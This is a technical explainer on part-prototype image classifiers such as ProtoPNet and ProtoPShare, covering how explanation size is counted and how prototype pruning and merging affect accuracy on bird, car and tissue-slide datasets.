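# Prototype count, sharing and sparsity in part-prototype image classifiers

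## How part-prototype classifiers work and how the size of an explanation is counted

A part-prototype classifier scores each class by how strongly certain stored example parts, called prototypes, appear in an image. Given a photograph of a woodpecker, it outputs a species name and the evidence for it, such as one region that resembles the head of a known red-bellied woodpecker and another that resembles its wing. Each prototype is a list of numbers that the model learns in training, and users see it as a small patch of a real photograph. Researchers call such models interpretable by design because the similarities that the user sees are the same numbers that the model adds up to reach its prediction. Post-hoc methods instead fit an explanation to a finished network.

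*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which made the approach popular and used 2,000 prototypes for 200 bird species. Much of the later work has tried to use fewer. How far it has succeeded depends on which of at least four quantities is counted.

### One photograph, step by step

Chen and colleagues use a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker as a worked example. The model receives the photograph as 224 by 224 pixels. The backbone, a neural network pretrained on the large general photo collection ImageNet, first turns it into a coarse grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a feature vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the configuration, that describes what that part of the picture looks like. A cell together with its region of the image is called a patch, so the photograph has 49 patches.

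A prototype is a vector of the same length, which means that one can measure its distance to any patch. If d is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance between patch and prototype, ProtoPNet's similarity score is

log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a small positive constant that keeps the score finite when the two coincide. The score falls as the distance grows, and it falls steeply at first. With ε at 0.0001, a perfect match scores about 9.2, a distance of 0.1 scores 4.6, and a distance of 1 scores only 0.69. Very distant patches score close to zero, never below it.

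For each prototype, the model computes 49 similarities and takes the highest as the prototype's activation, so a part that appears twice in the picture counts once. In the woodpecker photograph, a head prototype of the right species has an activation of 6.499 and a wing prototype 4.392. In a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the bird's head scores 3.954 against a head prototype of its own species and 1.447 against one of a Brewer's sparrow. With the same ε, these two sparrow scores correspond to distances of roughly 0.14 and 0.55.

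In the last step, the classification layer scores each class by taking a weighted sum of the activations, with one weight for each pair of prototype and class. The model predicts the class with the highest score. If the two woodpecker prototypes both have a weight of 1, together they contribute 10.891 points. Chen and colleagues compare the whole process to a scoring sheet.

If a weight is positive, the presence of a part counts in favour of a class, which is called positive reasoning. If it is negative, the part's presence lowers the class's score, so its absence works as evidence for the class, which is called negative reasoning. Chen and colleagues start training with a weight of 1 from each prototype to its own class and −0.5 to all the others. Late in training they penalise the weights to other classes to shrink them towards zero, because they want few arguments of the form "this is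 a woodpecker because it does not look like a sparrow". *PIP-Net*, a later model by Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, allows no negative weights.

The basic structure has stayed much the same since ProtoPNet, but the similarity score has changed. In *Beyond $L_2$*, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) list successors that replace the Euclidean distance with the angle between the patch and prototype vectors, or with a probability density around the prototype. Nearly all of them still take the maximum over patches.

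### Projection

A prototype is initially learned as a point in a space of a few hundred dimensions, and the point that best separates two sparrows may match no actual sparrow. After a first round of learning, the training procedure therefore replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest patch from a training image of the same class, a step called projection. The model can then display the photograph that contains the patch. To find the region to show, Chen and colleagues enlarge the 7 by 7 map of similarities to the size of the image and draw the smallest rectangle around the top 5% of its values. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, point out that this enlargement assumes the backbone has preserved spatial positions, so the rectangle may not cover everything that shaped the score.

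Moving the prototypes could also change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the change in class scores for a model with weights of 1 to a prototype's own class and 0 elsewhere. If projection moves each prototype only a little compared with its distance to the image's patches, the correct class's score falls by at most Δ = m log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), and no other class's score rises by more than Δ. Here m is the number of prototypes per class, and δ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the prototypes may move. A correct prediction therefore stays correct if the two highest class scores are at least 2Δ apart. The product inside the logarithm is always greater than 2, so with ten prototypes per class the required gap is more than 13.8 points, which is large compared with single activations of 4 or 6. The theorem therefore covers only confident predictions, and for the rest one has to measure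 accuracy again after projection.

### The two datasets, and parity with a black box

Most of the evidence in this field comes from two collections of photographs. CUB-200-2011, usually called CUB, has 11,788 images of 200 bird species, or about 59 per species. Stanford Cars has 16,185 images of 196 car models. Both are fine-grained, meaning that their classes share a general shape and differ in details, which suits a method that reasons from parts. CUB also includes the marked positions of 15 body parts (*Diverse by Design*, 2026), which researchers use to test whether a prototype tracks one part of the bird.

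Interpreting an accuracy figure on CUB requires knowing whether the photographs were cropped to the bird. ProtoPNet with a VGG19 backbone reached 78.0% on cropped images and 72.7% on full ones.

Accuracy parity means that a part-prototype classifier is about as accurate as a black box, here an ordinary classifier with the same backbone and training images but no prototypes. Chen and colleagues compared the two on cropped bird images using six backbones. The part-prototype classifier's accuracy ranged from 2.9 points above the black box's with VGG19 to 3.5 points below it with ResNet-152. On Stanford Cars, the difference was at most 3 points. "Comparable" is a fair description of these results, although a loss of 3.5 points is not negligible.

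How a prototype model compares with a black box depends partly on how well the black box was trained. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) reports 84.2% accuracy on CUB for a black box with a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone and 85.6% for its own prototype model. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) reports 88.4% for a black box with the same backbone and 87.6% for its prototype model. OPAL therefore beats its black box by 1.4 points and ProtoQuant trails its own by 0.8, even though ProtoQuant is 2 points more accurate than OPAL.

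### Why the number of parts matters

A person can check ten parts against a photograph, but checking two thousand is much harder. Nauta and colleagues cite the risk of overwhelming the user as a reason to want smaller models.

*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) provides some direct evidence on how many concepts people can handle. Most of its 125 online participants were asked to mark which of 8, 16 or 32 named concepts were present in a photograph. The median time per image rose from 17.4 seconds with 8 concepts to 27.5 with 16 and 46.2 with 32, while the share of present concepts that people recognised fell from 71.7% to 61.0% and then 56.8%. When participants chose between explanations of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, 82% picked 8, 16 or 32, and 6% picked 64. The paper advises staying under 32, and *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors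 of Vision Models* (2026) still cites that figure as the upper limit. At the fastest pace in the experiment, about 1.4 seconds per concept, checking 2,000 parts would take 48 minutes for a single photograph.

The experiment used words such as "bed" rather than image patches, so the exact limit may not carry over to prototypes. The class that followed from people's answers matched the model's output about as often with 32 concepts (63.6%) as with 8 (64.8%), but people clearly took longer and were less careful when there were more concepts.

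Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, add that the best explanation size depends on the user and the task. They also distinguish the explanation of the whole model from the explanation of a single prediction, which is always a subset of it. An auditor who wants to know everything a model could rely on needs the whole-model explanation, while someone who doubts one identification needs only the explanation of that prediction.

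### Four ways to count

The definitions in common use come from Nauta and colleagues' work on PIP-Net.

*Global size* is the number of prototypes in the model with at least one non-zero class weight.

*Local size* is the number of prototypes used to explain one prediction. It can be counted for all classes or only for the predicted class. The first count includes every prototype with an activation above 0.1 in the image and a non-zero weight for at least one class. The second includes only those with a non-zero weight for the predicted class. The threshold suits PIP-Net, where activations lie between 0 and 1, but researchers disagree about how to apply the measure to other models.

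*Sparsity* is the share of weights in the classification layer that are zero. In *This Looks Better than That* (2024), "prototype sparsity" instead means a score based on how many distinct prototypes a model uses.

A toy model with three classes and six prototypes illustrates the four numbers. Two of the classes share one prototype, the pointed crest. The last column gives the activations for one photograph of a cardinal.

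| Prototype | Weight for cardinal | Weight for blue jay | Weight for crow | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Black face | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Pointed crest | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Barred blue wing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Black wing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Heavy black bill | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |

The cardinal scores 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.70 = 2.40, the blue jay 0.75 and the crow 0.32, so the prediction is right. Every prototype has a non-zero weight for at least one class, which makes the global size 6. Four activations exceed 0.1, so the local size for all classes is 4. One of those four, the black wing, has no weight for the cardinal, so the local size for the predicted class is 3. Of the 18 weights, 11 are zero, a sparsity of 61%.

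Small changes to the model or the photograph move some of these numbers and leave others where they were:

| Change | Global size | Local size, all classes | Local size, predicted class | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 3 | 61% |
| Set the bill's one weight to zero | 5 | 4 | 3 | 67% |
| Replace every zero weight by −0.5 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| New cardinal photograph, all activations above 0.1 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 61% |

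Setting the bill prototype's weights to zero makes the model smaller but doesn't simplify the explanation of this photograph, where the bill was barely detected. Whether sparsity rises or falls depends on how the weights are counted. If the bill's row is deleted from the layer instead, 9 of the remaining 15 weights are zero, and sparsity drops to 60%. The negative weights don't change the prediction (the scores become about 2.2, −0.3 and −0.9), but they reduce sparsity to zero. They also add the black wing to the explanation for the cardinal, as evidence against that class.

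A model can have a sparsity above 99% and still give very large explanations, which matters when reading published tables. If every prototype belongs to exactly one class and has zero weight for all the others, the share of zero weights is 1 − 1/K for K classes, however many prototypes each class has. For 200 bird species, sparsity is therefore 99.5% whether each species has one prototype or ten.

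Schlinge and colleagues retrained three designs on CUB with the same backbone and counted a prototype as locally active if its activation exceeded a tenth of the highest activation in the image. ProtoPNet had a global size of 2,000, an average local size of 1,348 and a sparsity of 99.30%. PIP-Net had a global size of 858, an average local size of 68 and a sparsity of 99.31%. The two models have nearly the same sparsity, but ProtoPNet's explanation of a single prediction is about twenty times larger. ProtoPool, whose classes share a common pool of prototypes, had by far the smallest global size, 205, but also the lowest sparsity, 96.04%, and an average local size of 168. Schlinge and colleagues warn that their training departs from the original recipes and expect it to lower performance, so these counts may not match those of the original models.

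## ProtoPNet: ten prototypes for every class

Chen and colleagues set the number of prototypes at ten per class before training, which gives ProtoPNet 2,000 prototypes for the 200 classes in CUB and 1,960 for the 196 car models in Stanford Cars. Each prototype is permanently assigned to one class, so the total grows in proportion to the number of classes, and a ProtoPNet for 1,000 classes would have 10,000. The classification layer has one weight for every pair of prototype and class, so its size grows with the square of the number of classes, from 400,000 weights for CUB to 10 million for 1,000 classes.

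This growth mostly affects someone auditing the whole model, who has ten more prototypes to inspect for each species added. If each prototype had zero weight to every class but its own, explaining a single "cardinal" prediction would still take only ten prototypes, however many other species the model covered.

### Why ten

With a VGG16 backbone, increasing the number of prototypes per class from five to ten raised ProtoPNet's accuracy on cropped CUB images from 72.4% to 76.1%. Increasing it to fifteen added only another 0.1 points, so ten is a reasonable choice, at least for that backbone.

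*ProtoPShare* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2020) trained ProtoPNets with fewer prototypes per class from the start. Two per class gave 72.6% accuracy with ResNet-34, against the 79.2% that Chen and colleagues had reported with ten. Five per class gave 71.5% with ResNet-152 (78.0% with ten) but only 46.2% with DenseNet-121 (80.2% with ten). The DenseNet-121 result looks more like a failed training run than a shortage of prototypes, since halving the number of prototypes lowered VGG16's accuracy by less than 4 points.

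*AudioProtoPNet* (2024) applies the design to recordings of bird sounds, with ConvNeXt as the backbone. Models with five, ten and twenty prototypes per class performed about equally well, and models with one were only slightly worse. The right number therefore seems to depend on the data and the backbone. It may also differ between classes within one dataset. Terns, for example, are harder to recognise than cardinals, but ProtoPNet gives both classes ten prototypes.

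### How training keeps the classes apart

In the first stage of training, the backbone and the prototypes change while the weights of the classification layer stay fixed. For each training photograph, let D_own be the smallest squared distance between any of its patches and any prototype of its own class. Let D_other be the smallest squared distance between any of its patches and any prototype of another class. Training then minimises

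cross-entropy + λ₁ · average(D_own) − λ₂ · average(D_other)

Cross-entropy is the standard penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. The D_own term is the *cluster loss*, which falls when each photograph has at least one patch close to a prototype of its own class. The D_other term is the *separation loss*, which falls when patches move away from the prototypes of other classes. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight these terms, and Rymarczyk and colleagues set them to 0.8 and 0.08.

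Only the closest prototype enters D_own. Once a photograph matches one of its class's ten prototypes well, the cluster loss is low whatever the other nine look like, so several of the ten can end up on the same part. In an early ProtoPNet, projection moved two prototypes of the common tern onto the same patch. Each had a weight of 1.323 for the tern, so together they act as one prototype with a weight of 2.646. A class can therefore have fewer than ten distinct prototypes.

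Duplicates across classes are a bigger obstacle to a small model. D_other depends on the closest match between a photograph and a prototype of the wrong class, and with birds that match will often be on a part that two species share. For example, Rymarczyk and colleagues note that ProtoPNet has separate eye prototypes for Henslow's sparrow and Lincoln's sparrow.

Suppose that so far only Henslow's sparrow has an eye prototype, and that the eye in a photograph of a Lincoln's sparrow is at a distance of 0.1 from it. The similarity score from the previous section then gives an activation of 4.6. The starting weights of 1 and −0.5 still apply in this stage, so the eye adds 4.6 points to the score for Henslow's sparrow and subtracts 2.3 from the score for Lincoln's. Probabilities depend exponentially on class scores, so this 6.9-point swing multiplies the odds of Henslow's sparrow, the wrong class,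 over Lincoln's by about 1,000. At a distance of 1, the swing is 1.04 points and the odds rise less than threefold. Both the cross-entropy and the separation loss therefore fall if training moves the features of the two eyes further apart, however alike the eyes look in the photographs.

A shared prototype would avoid the conflict without weakening the evidence against other species. Compare two ways of representing the eye, assuming that every match has an activation of 4.6:

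| | Points for each of the two sparrows | Points for each of the other 198 species | Lead of the sparrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two class-specific eye prototypes | 4.6 − 2.3 = 2.3 | −2.3 − 2.3 = −4.6 | 6.9 |
| One shared eye prototype, weight 1 for both | 4.6 | −2.3 | 6.9 |

The second prototype gives the user one more thing to inspect and doesn't help to tell any two species apart.

ProtoPNet's training procedure makes it hard for classes to share a prototype. The weights are fixed during the first stage, and projection can only move a prototype to a patch from its own class. The last stage adjusts the weights, but it penalizes a positive weight from the Henslow's eye prototype to Lincoln's sparrow as much as a negative weight of the same size. Chen and colleagues intended this because they wanted each prototype to show something characteristic of only one class. That makes sense for showing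 what distinguishes a species, but birds of different species share many parts.

Rymarczyk and colleagues found pairs of prototypes, such as two of car fenders or two of bright bellies with greyish wings, that look alike to a person but lie far apart in the trained feature space. They attribute this to the separation loss, which pushes prototypes of different classes apart during training. They also mention differences in colour, so the loss may not be the only cause.

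### The original pruning rule

Chen and colleagues did provide a way to shrink the model after training. They had noticed that some prototypes have nearest training patches from a mixture of classes, and that these prototypes usually show background. The pruning rule removes them in five steps, given here with commonly used settings:

1. Project all prototypes onto training patches, as the instructions for the *ProtoPNet* code require.
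2. For each prototype, find the k = 6 nearest patches in the training photographs.
3. Count how many of the six come from photographs of the prototype's own class.
4. Remove the prototype if the count is below a threshold, τ = 3.
5. Retrain the classification layer on the prototypes that remain.

After projection, a prototype coincides with a patch of its own class, so one of its six nearest patches is certain to come from that class. At least two more must do so for the prototype to be kept. A prototype for the yellow wing stripe of the golden-winged warbler is kept because its nearest patches all show that species. A prototype for the foliage behind a downy woodpecker is likely to be removed, because similar foliage appears behind warblers and hummingbirds.

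In *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023), Wang, Liu and colleagues measured the rule's effect on a ProtoPNet with a VGG19 backbone on cropped CUB images. They also tested two variants with an extra loss term. In the "support" variant, this term pulls prototypes towards similar ones of other classes, and in the "trivial" variant, it pushes them further away.

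| Model | Prototypes removed | Accuracy before pruning | After pruning | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 666 | 78.2% | 74.4% | 78.0% |
| Trivial variant | 701 | 78.6% | 74.4% | 78.3% |
| Support variant | 409 | 79.7% | 74.7% | 79.4% |

The rule removed a third of the standard ProtoPNet's prototypes, leaving 1,334, or between six and seven per species. Accuracy first fell by 3.8 points, so the model had been relying on the removed prototypes. Retraining the weights recovered all but 0.2 points. The rule removed fewer prototypes with other backbones, cutting 17% with ResNet-34 (1,655 remain) and 13% with ResNet-152 (1,734 remain).

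The support variant's prototypes lie close to those of similar species. One shows the head of a Laysan albatross, and its nearest neighbour from another class is the head of a sooty albatross. The pruning rule removed far fewer of these prototypes, although they might be expected to fail a test for mixed neighbours more often, and the model was 1.5 points more accurate before pruning. Wang and colleagues conclude that support prototypes land on the background less often. Keeping look-alike parts of different species far apart, as the separation loss encourages, was evidently not necessary for accuracy here.

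In their experiments, Rymarczyk and colleagues could not make the pruning rule remove more than about 30% of the prototypes, even with thresholds up to 5. At a threshold of 5, a prototype is kept only if at least five of its six nearest patches come from its own class, so most ProtoPNet prototypes must have neighbourhoods that are almost pure, as one would expect from training with a separation loss. For the same reason, the rule does not remove duplicates across classes. If the eyes of the two sparrows are far enough apart in feature space, each eye prototype has neighbours from its own species and both are kept. A pruned model still has several prototypes for every class, and its size still grows with the number of classes.

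### What the rule throws away

Rymarczyk and colleagues judged that around 30% of the prototypes the rule had removed showed meaningful parts of a bird or car rather than background, which was more than they had expected. The rule removes prototypes whose neighbours come from several classes, which is true of foliage but also of any part that several species share. If training has not separated the eyes of two sparrow species, the rule removes their eye prototypes just as it removes prototypes of leaves. The best candidates for sharing are therefore among the first prototypes removed. Rymarczyk and colleagues proposed merge-pruning instead, which lets a class use a similar prototype from another class.

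They estimated the 30% by eye and support it with example images. If the same share held for the VGG19 model above, about 200 of the 666 removed prototypes would have shown bird parts. Over 450, almost a quarter of the original 2,000, would have shown background, even though the photographs were cropped to the bird.

Accuracy recovered almost completely, which suggests that the remaining prototypes could replace whatever useful parts were lost. The objection is stronger for explanations. A user who asks why the model called a bird a Lincoln's sparrow may no longer be shown the eye, which is a sensible reason. Removing background prototypes also has a drawback, because foliage makes a seabird less likely. An explanation that includes foliage may look worse but still correctly describe what the model had learned.

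### Pruning on medical slides

*ProtoMIL* (Rymarczyk, Pardyl and colleagues, 2021) adapts ProtoPNet and its pruning rule to microscope images of tissue. A scanned slide can have billions of pixels but only one diagnosis, so ProtoMIL cuts it into small tiles, compares each tile with the prototypes and combines the results, giving more weight to the tiles that matter most. Its models have five or ten prototypes for each of two classes, or 10 or 20 in total before pruning. With so few classes, the linear growth in prototype count does no harm.

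The effect of the pruning rule also depends on the number of classes. On CUB, a patch that resembles a prototype by chance has about a 1 in 200 chance of coming from the prototype's species. With two equally common classes, the chance is one half. A prototype that shows tissue found in both classes would then have on average three or four patches from its own class among its six nearest, including the prototype's own patch, and would usually pass a threshold of three. ProtoMIL sets the threshold automatically and removes at most 40% of the prototypes.

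The table gives averages over several runs. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Tissue and dataset | Prototypes | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, Bisque | 20 → 13.6 | 76.7% → 73.0% | 0.886 → 0.867 |
| Colon, Colon Cancer | 20 → 15.7 | 81.3% → 81.8% | 0.932 → 0.880 |
| Breast, Camelyon16 | 10 → 6.4 | 87.3% → 85.9% | 0.935 → 0.937 |
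| Lung, TCGA-NSCLC | 10 → 7.6 | 83.7% → 81.1% | 0.918 → 0.880 |
| Kidney, TCGA-RCC | 10 → 6.2 | 94.7% → 91.5% | 0.988 → 0.955 |

On average, pruning removed about 30% of the prototypes. *ProtoMIL* describes the effect on performance as not noticeable except for the AUC on colon tissue, which seems to understate it. Accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.7 points on four of the five datasets, even after further training. The standard errors are between 1.0 and 2.4 points, so no single drop is conclusive, but together the four drops are some evidence that pruning reduced accuracy.

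The kidney figures before pruning are probably a mistake. In the paper's main comparison, 94.66% and 0.988 are the results of a competing model, TransMIL, while ProtoMIL has 92.79% and 0.961. If the main comparison is right, pruning lowered accuracy on kidney slides by 1.3 points, not 3.2. Either way, pruning removed about four prototypes, and a pathologist could already have read the whole model before that.

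### Designs that kept the count or multiplied it

Some successors to ProtoPNet aimed to improve the prototypes without changing their number. TesNet, the best-known example, gives each class its own subspace, a flat slice of the feature space, spanned by a fixed number of prototypes at right angles to one another. Training also keeps the subspaces of different classes apart. Because of the right angles, two prototypes of the same class can't point in the same direction, which prevents the duplication seen with the common tern. The right angles don't prevent duplicates across classes, because each prototype still belongs to a single class.

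TesNet therefore still has 2,000 prototypes on CUB. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) lists TesNet's accuracy as 81.5% with DenseNet-161, against 80.1% for ProtoPNet with the same backbone and number of prototypes. With ResNet-34, TesNet reaches 80.7%, which is 1.5 points above the figure Chen and colleagues reported for ProtoPNet. Better-organised prototypes can thus improve accuracy, but a person inspecting the model still has just as many prototypes to examine.

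Unlike pruning, ensembling increases the number of prototypes. Chen and colleagues added up the class scores of three ProtoPNets with different backbones and reached 84.8% accuracy on cropped CUB images, compared with 80.2% for the best of the three alone. They argue that the ensemble stays interpretable because a sum of scoring sheets is itself a scoring sheet. The combined sheet does have the same form, but it has 30 prototypes per species and 6,000 in total. An ensemble of five has 10,000. Chen and colleagues also compare their ensemble with single black-box models such as B-CNN, which reached 85.1%. This comparison is less even than one between single models, because black boxes can also gain from being combined.

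The accuracy gained from extra prototypes shrinks quickly. On Stanford Dogs, a dataset of dog photographs, Wang and colleagues list accuracies of 79.7% for one ProtoPNet, 83.6% for three combined and 84.1% for five. Going from three models to five adds two thirds more prototypes but raises accuracy by only half a percentage point.

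## ProtoPShare: merging similar prototypes after training

ProtoPNet's pruning rule can only delete a prototype, even when it shows a part that several species have in common. ProtoPShare (Rymarczyk et al., preprint 2020, KDD 2021) merges similar prototypes instead. If one prototype shows the eye of a Henslow's sparrow and another the eye of a Lincoln's sparrow, ProtoPShare removes one of them and lets both species use the other. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of part-prototype models, lists such sharing as one remedy for models with too many prototypes.

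With a ResNet-34 backbone, merging reduced the number of prototypes for CUB from 2,000 to 400, and the merged model's accuracy was 74.7%. This model is much smaller than the original pruning rule usually produces, but 4.5 points less accurate than the full ProtoPNet of Chen and colleagues.

### The merging procedure

The method, called merge-pruning, starts from a finished model:

1. Train a ProtoPNet in the usual way, with ten class-specific prototypes per class.
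2. Compute how similar each prototype is to every other one.
3. Pick the most similar pairs, enough to merge a fixed share of the prototypes, such as 5%.
4. In each pair, remove one prototype and add its class weights to those of the other.
5. Retrain the classification layer for 25 iterations.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop before accuracy collapses.

Adding the weights is what makes a prototype shared. Suppose the Henslow's eye prototype has weights of 1 for Henslow's sparrow and 0 for Lincoln's, and the Lincoln's eye prototype has 0 and 1. After the merge, the surviving prototype has a weight of 1 for both. If the two prototypes had exactly the same activation in a photograph, every class score stays as it was. Otherwise, when prototype p gives way to prototype q, the score of each class changes by

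(weight of p for the class) × (activation of q − activation of p)

A merged prototype can be merged again. In one of the preprint's examples, eighteen prototypes from seventeen species become a single prototype for a belly that is brighter than the wings. At least one species must have contributed more than one prototype, so merge-pruning can also remove duplicates within a class, such as the two identical tern prototypes in the early ProtoPNet.

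Producing the small model takes a lot of computation. The code that Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues released requires a fully trained ProtoPNet before merging can begin, so training still uses ten prototypes for every class. The work in step 2 also grows quickly with the number of prototypes, because 2,000 prototypes form about 2 million pairs, and the 10,000 prototypes of a model with 1,000 classes would form about 50 million. The same group later gave the extra training stage as a reason for developing ProtoPool.

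### Measuring similarity by activations

An obvious way to find similar prototypes is to look for small distances between their vectors. ProtoPNet's separation loss makes this unreliable, because it pushes the prototypes of different classes apart even when they show the same part. Rymarczyk and colleagues therefore compare how two prototypes respond to the training photographs. If a(p, x) is the activation of prototype p in photograph x, their *data-dependent similarity* is

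similarity(p, q) = 1 / Σ (a(p, x) − a(q, x))²

where the sum runs over all training photographs. The similarity is high if the two prototypes have nearly the same activation in every photograph, wherever their vectors lie.

If p has a weight of 1 for its class, the formula for the change in scores shows that the sum in the denominator equals the total squared change that the merge causes in that class's scores on the training photographs. Merging the most similar pair therefore changes those scores least, before any retraining.

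A toy model has three prototypes, A, B and C, each from a different species. The distance between A and B is 1, and the distance between A and C is 0.2. For each of four training photographs, the table gives the distance from each prototype to the nearest patch, with the activation in brackets (ε is 0.0001, as before).

| Photograph | Prototype A | Prototype B | Prototype C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 (5.95) | 0.05 (5.95) | 0.25 (2.83) |
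| 2 | 0.10 (4.61) | 0.10 (4.61) | 0.30 (2.49) |
| 3 | 0.20 (3.26) | 0.20 (3.26) | 0.00 (9.21) |
| 4 | 3.00 (0.11) | 2.00 (0.22) | 2.80 (0.12) |

For A and B, the squared differences add up to 0.014, which gives a similarity of about 72. For A and C, they add up to 49.7, which gives a similarity of 0.02. A rule based on distance would still merge A with C. Their responses differ so much because activations change steeply when a patch is close to a prototype. Replacing A with C would lower the score of A's class by 3.1 points in photograph 1 and raise it by 6 points in photograph 3. Replacing A with B would change the score only in photograph 4, by 0.12 points.

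A weakness of the formula is that it uses only each prototype's highest activation in a photograph and ignores where it occurs. In the example, a patch at a distance of 0.05 from A is at least 0.95 away from B, so A and B must match different patches in photograph 1. The same holds for any two prototypes that lie far apart and both respond strongly to a photograph. The two patches might be neighbouring cells that cover the same belly, or they might be a belly and a beak that always appear together, and the formula can't distinguish these cases.

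Two prototypes that respond weakly to everything also get a high similarity, regardless of what they show. Rymarczyk and colleagues plotted the distances between all pairs of prototypes and found a cluster of very small values under the data-dependent measure that was absent under the Euclidean one. They suspect these pairs show the same part but lie far apart in feature space. Some could equally be pairs of prototypes that respond weakly to everything.

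It is unclear how often merging joins unrelated parts. The merged prototypes in the paper's illustrations show matching parts, such as bellies or car fenders, and in a study with 57 people, most answers favoured pairs chosen by activations over pairs chosen by distance. But mixed prototypes are enough of a problem in this family of models that *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) proposes splitting them. Its method, YoursProtoP, sorts the patches of an inconsistent prototype into two groups, copies the prototype and its class weights, and trains only the original and the copy so that each represents one group.

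### A theorem on unchanged predictions

Rymarczyk and colleagues prove that merging leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the model was confident enough. The theorem closely follows the one Chen and colleagues proved for projection. It makes the same assumption about the class weights and requires each removed prototype to lie close to its replacement in feature space. The maximum distance allowed depends on a number δ between 0 and 1.

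If the correct class has lost n prototypes to merging, its score falls by at most

n × log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

The score of any other class rises by at most the same expression, where n is the number of prototypes that class has lost. The prediction stays the same if the gap between the two highest scores is at least the largest possible fall in the top score plus the largest possible rise in any other score.

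Every merged prototype adds between 0.69 and 0.81 points to the bound, even if it was practically identical to its replacement. This is because, as in the projection theorem, the product inside the logarithm is always greater than 2, and it reaches its maximum of 2.25 at δ = 0.5.

Going from 2,000 prototypes to 400 removes eight per class on average. If the correct class and its closest rival have each lost eight, and no other class has lost more, the required gap is sixteen times the amount per prototype:

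| δ | Bound per merged prototype | Gap required for eight merges per class |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.69 | 11.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 11.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 13.0 |
| close to 1 | 0.69 | 11.1 |

The head and wing of the woodpecker in the first section together contributed 10.9 points, so the guarantee needs a lead larger than two good matches contribute. With a gap of 11.1 points, the model assigns the correct species about 65,000 times the probability of the runner-up.

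The bound is so large because one step in the proof is loose. The change in activation is the logarithm of a product of two fractions, and the proof takes the worst case of each fraction separately. For the correct class, these worst cases can't occur together, because the first requires the new prototype to coincide with a patch and the second requires it to be as far from that patch as the assumptions allow.

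A more direct argument gives much tighter limits. Under the theorem's conditions, the distance from the correct class's prototype to the patch grows by a factor of at most √(1 + δ), so the activation falls by at most log(1 + δ), which does go to zero for near-identical prototypes. A similar argument limits the rise for the other classes to −2 log(2 − √(1 + δ)) per prototype when δ is small. With δ at 0.01, both limits are about 0.01, and eight merges per class require a gap of only 0.16 points instead of 11.2.

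This improvement depends on measuring distances to the patches of the photograph being classified, as Chen and colleagues do in their theorem. The ProtoPShare theorem instead uses the distance to the nearest patch in the whole training set. After projection, each prototype coincides with a training patch, so that distance is zero, and the theorem's conditions rule out merging any two prototypes that differ at all.

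Even with a tighter bound, the theorem would not cover the merges that the data-dependent similarity is meant to find. It requires the two prototypes to be close in feature space, and those pairs are far apart. In the toy model, A and B are 1 apart, but for photograph 1, where the nearest patch is 0.05 away, the theorem would require them to be within about 0.02 of each other, whatever the value of δ. The support for merging such pairs therefore comes from the experiments.

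### Accuracy on birds and cars

All the models below classify cropped CUB photographs. The column for 2,000 prototypes gives the accuracies Chen and colleagues reported for ProtoPNet. The last two columns show controls from the preprint, which had the merged model's final number of prototypes from the start.

| Backbone | ProtoPNet with 2,000 | Final number of prototypes | ProtoPShare | ProtoPNet trained small | Shared from the start |
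|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 400 | 74.7% | 72.6% | 68.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 1,000 | 73.6% | 71.5% | 69.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 1,000 | 74.7% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 600 | 76.5% | 70.8% | 68.2% |

The merged models are 3.6 to 5.5 points less accurate than the full ProtoPNets. The two sets of figures come from different research groups, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. But the gap is hard to reconcile with the conference version, which Rymarczyk (2023) reprints in his doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Deep Learning with Prototypical Parts for Supervised and Weakly-Supervised Learning*. Its results table is described as showing the smallest numbers of prototypes that preserve baseline accuracy. According to the thesis itself, the number of prototypes can be reduced by a factor of five without a significant drop in accuracy,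 while the conference paper's conclusion gives a factor of up to three.

On Stanford Cars, merging reduced 1,960 prototypes to 480 with ResNet-34 and to 980 with DenseNet-121. The accuracies were 86.4% and 84.8%.

### Comparison with simpler methods

The simplest alternative is to train a ProtoPNet with few prototypes from the start. This is only 2.1 percentage points less accurate than merging with the two ResNets, but 5.7 points less accurate with DenseNet-161. On ResNet-34, training with 400 prototypes gives 72.6% accuracy and avoids training the large model.

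The 28-point advantage with DenseNet-121 probably means little. The preceding section suggested that the 46.2% came from a failed training run, and the conference version adds some evidence for this. For the DenseNet-121 model that shared prototypes from the start, it reports 69.9% instead of 37.6% on CUB, and 82.6% instead of 63.6% on Stanford Cars. The other three CUB results for this control didn't change. The conference version leaves out the row for ProtoPNets trained small, so there is no corrected figure to replace the 46.2%.

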